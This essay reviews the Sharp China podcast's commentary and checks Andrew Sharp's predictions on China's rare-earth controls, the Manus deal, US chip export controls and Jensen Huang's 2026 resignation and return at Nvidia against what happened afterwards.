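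Thompson, who does not regularly appear on the show, said he wanted it to feature Bishop's own opinions. He found Sinocism essential, but it mostly summarises what Chinese and foreign sources have reported, and he had always hoped for more of Bishop's views. Sharp's job was to draw them out. His biography lists no work in or on China before 2022. Thompson invited listeners to email questions "for Bill", which shows that he expected them to want Bishop's answers.

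After a year of the show, Stratechery interviewed both hosts about it, the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, AI in China, TikTok and President Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping near San Francisco. Besides technology, the show covers Chinese politics and the economy. Thompson's site listed an episode of 3 December 2026 about political purges, a rescue of the stock market and an American warning to companies that do business in China.

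Besides interviewing Bishop about China, Sharp has come to offer his own views. He often adds them to his summaries of Bishop's comments in Stratechery's weekly digest, and he has developed several of them in Sharp Text columns. He is much more willing to take a firm position on Beijing than on AI.

### Did Xi have a bad moment?

On 9 October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Stratechery pointed out that the rules looked like America's chip controls, which also apply to goods made in other countries. President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, then softened his tone and wrote that Xi had just had a bad moment.

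Sharp agreed with Trump's description and made it the question of his first Sharp Text column. He gave two reasons in that week's digest: the controls might not change the trade war as much as China hoped, and they would "galvanize world leaders" to reduce their dependence on China faster and work more closely with the United States.

Investors that week seemed to expect another "TACO", short for "Trump always chickens out", a joke about the president's habit of announcing tariffs and then withdrawing them. Bishop explained why they might be mistaken and said the following weeks would probably be volatile. He was talking about what Washington would do next, while Sharp was talking about what other governments would do over a longer period, so their views were compatible.

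Investors were roughly right. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. Trump dropped the 100 percent tariff, halved the 20 percent tariff he had imposed over fentanyl, and suspended for a year a new rule extending American export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the narrower rare earth licensing rules it had introduced in April.

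That counts against the first of Sharp's reasons. The rule on subsidiaries was only ten days old when China announced its controls, and removing it was very likely one of Beijing's aims. China gave up a threat it had not yet carried out and got real concessions in return. Sharp could answer that the concessions were temporary and that most of the tariffs remained.

His second reason has held up better, though the evidence is mixed. Within three weeks of the announcement, the United States had signed agreements on critical minerals with Australia and Japan. Australia had been offering such a deal since early 2025, so the controls at most sped it up. Some governments that wanted to depend less on China were also quarrelling with Washington about tariffs. Canada, for example, agreed in January 2026 to let in a quota of Chinese electric cars at a much lower tariff. Sharp expected countries moving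 away from China to move closer to the United States, but that did not happen with Canada.

Even a government determined to leave a supplier can remain dependent on it for years. Thompson, writing in the same week, agreed that America could fix its dependence by building mines and refineries, but warned that it might not manage to. He called the problem partly self-inflicted. Sharp probably wouldn't dispute this.

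Sharp disclosed a family investment in a critical-minerals business, which would gain if governments paid for supplies from outside China, as he predicted they would. Regardless of that investment, readers can check his prediction against events more easily than they can check his judgment of how urgent the matter is.

### Manus and the long game

In April 2026 Sharp saw a good example of a more general fault in China's move to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and then reincorporated in Singapore. Thompson and Sharp's subscriber digest that week said Meta had already paid and absorbed the company's products and employees when the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, moved to block the deal. Sharp called it "a terrific mess".

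He and Bishop discussed the case on Sharp China, and Sharp followed with a column, "Beijing Is Not Playing the Long Game". He complained that every week somebody in the Western media repeats the cliché that China is playing a long game, and said readers should not believe it. He argued that the Communist Party's strategies, at home and abroad, are "generally reactive, not proactive, and often counterproductive".

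Manus fits the first half of that description well. A government with a settled plan for keeping AI companies Chinese would presumably have acted when Manus moved to Singapore, or at least before the buyer paid. It is harder to say whether the decision was counterproductive. Chinese founders may respond by leaving earlier and cutting their ties more thoroughly, and foreign buyers now have a reason to stay away. But the next founder may also conclude that moving to Singapore is pointless, which would suit Beijing.

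The rare-earth controls support Sharp's argument in that they came soon after the American rule on subsidiaries and look like a response to it. But they are also the best evidence against him, because China could make the threat only because it had come to dominate the mining and refining of these metals over decades. The Baskaran interview that Sharp recommended covered the Chinese market abuses that had helped ruin Western producers. In 2014, Beijing similarly set up a state fund to build a domestic chip industry, and the fund launched its third round, worth $47 billion, in May 2024.

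The claim seems right about much of Beijing's diplomacy and sudden regulatory decisions like the one on Manus, but too strong if it is meant to cover industrial policy. Sharp did say "generally," which allows for exceptions. He was also criticizing commentators who treat every Chinese move as part of a plan, and that criticism can be right even if some of the plans are real.

Sharp China was similarly skeptical of big claims when Trump visited Beijing in 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Sharp told subscribers that the episode, which covered ten questions about the summit, explained why talk of one side having the "upper hand" tends to be overblown and why both governments had reason to seek time and stability. The show had also predicted that the summit would produce little, and the results did look underwhelming as Trump left. Sharp presented these as points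 from the conversation and did not say which were Bishop's.

### Chip controls and Jensen Huang

The show's longest-running subject is probably US controls on chip exports to China, which Stratechery asked both hosts about in 2023. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the chips used to train large AI models. The first rules limited chips partly by interconnect speed, which is how fast they can pass data to one another. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with a third of the interconnects disabled. The A800 was legal to export and defeated much of the rules' purpose until Washington tightened them a year later.

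Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, argued against the controls for years. "Export control was a failure," he said in May 2025 (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). That October, Fortune (2025) reported him saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, and that no policymaker could think that was a good result. He also said that about half the world's AI researchers were in China, and he thought it was a mistake not to have them building on American technology. Thompson interviewed him about chip controls for Stratechery's subscribers in May 2025, while in Taiwan. It was their fourth interview.

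In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than it had been allowed to sell in China, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. But in a later interview, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang still put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero and said the policy had "already largely backfired".

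Huang had a large financial interest in that conclusion, but independent critics of the controls share it. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argued in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the controls push Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so create the rival America fears. He also thought restrictions on computing power can't work unless they keep spreading to more of the digital economy.

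Some of Mueller's evidence supports the other side, though. He noted that Beijing had been discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, and cited the $47 billion fund as part of its drive for self-sufficiency. If Beijing wants its own chip industry regardless, American sales would not have prevented one, and Huang's missing market share is partly China's doing. The controls may still have sped up that industry's growth by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers. The dispute is over whether that harm outweighs the benefit of keeping the best chips out of Chinese hands in the meantime.

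Sharp's column "Jensen Huang Was Always Going to Lose" came out on 12 November 2026, the same day Huang resigned. Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, and he faced allegations of relationships with at least two Nvidia employees. Congress was also looking into claims that Nvidia's customers had diverted advanced chips to China.

For a few days, Huang's career at Nvidia seemed to be over. He said on 17 November that he would return if invited, but Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Tao and Chi (2026) reported in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that the company had also set up a standing committee on national security and export controls. The next day Thompson wrote that Huang probably wasn't coming back.

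He came back five days later. Trump had publicly called for his return on Sunday, 22 November, and the board voted unanimously to reinstate him on Monday. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The Trump administration had assured Nvidia that it saw no national security problem. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump also said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with the export controls.

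As a statement about Huang's job, Sharp's title was out of date in eleven days, but it holds up much better as a statement about Huang's campaign against the controls. The word "always" also implies a cause older than the scandal, and Thompson (2026), in *Obituaries*, offered one four days after the column. He thought the affairs were only the nominal reason for Huang's fall, and that the older cause was Huang's failure to adjust once Washington had come to regard Nvidia as a defence contractor. In his account, Nvidia obeyed the letter of the rules but ignored their spirit, first with the A800 and then, in all likelihood, in its oversight of companies in Singapore alleged to be fronts for Chinese buyers.

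Thompson distinguished between renting chips, which is legal, and smuggling them. Chinese companies may rent time on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, although supporters of the controls want to close that gap. Shipping the chips on to China is illegal. Megaspeed, where the woman at the centre of the scandal was an executive, officially rented out chips and allegedly shipped them to China. Thompson described talk of the Chinese military as an ultimate customer as "whispers".

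Thompson's explanation of why Huang was bound to fall looks weaker now that Huang has been restored. A company that Washington treats as a defence contractor can evidently survive a scandal if the president likes its chief executive. Huang's policy position, however, has not recovered. The Commerce Department finalised an AI export rule within days of his resignation, as Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated the China Hawks* (2026), found that the affair had given new momentum to policymakers who want tighter limits on business with China. A year earlier, Huang had called the term "China hawk" a badge of shame.

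His return reversed none of this. On 30 November, the day before he was due to begin a series of hearings in Congress, Nvidia announced new safeguards (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). Companies that rent out its chips would have to verify their users' identities and locations. Nvidia would also apply a Commerce Department licensing rule to data centres anywhere in the world that supply computing power to restricted countries, including China, which would address the gap Thompson had described. It also promised to support congressional efforts to limit chip transfers. Sharp and Bishop discussed the hearings that Thursday, under the title "Jensen Goes to Washington".
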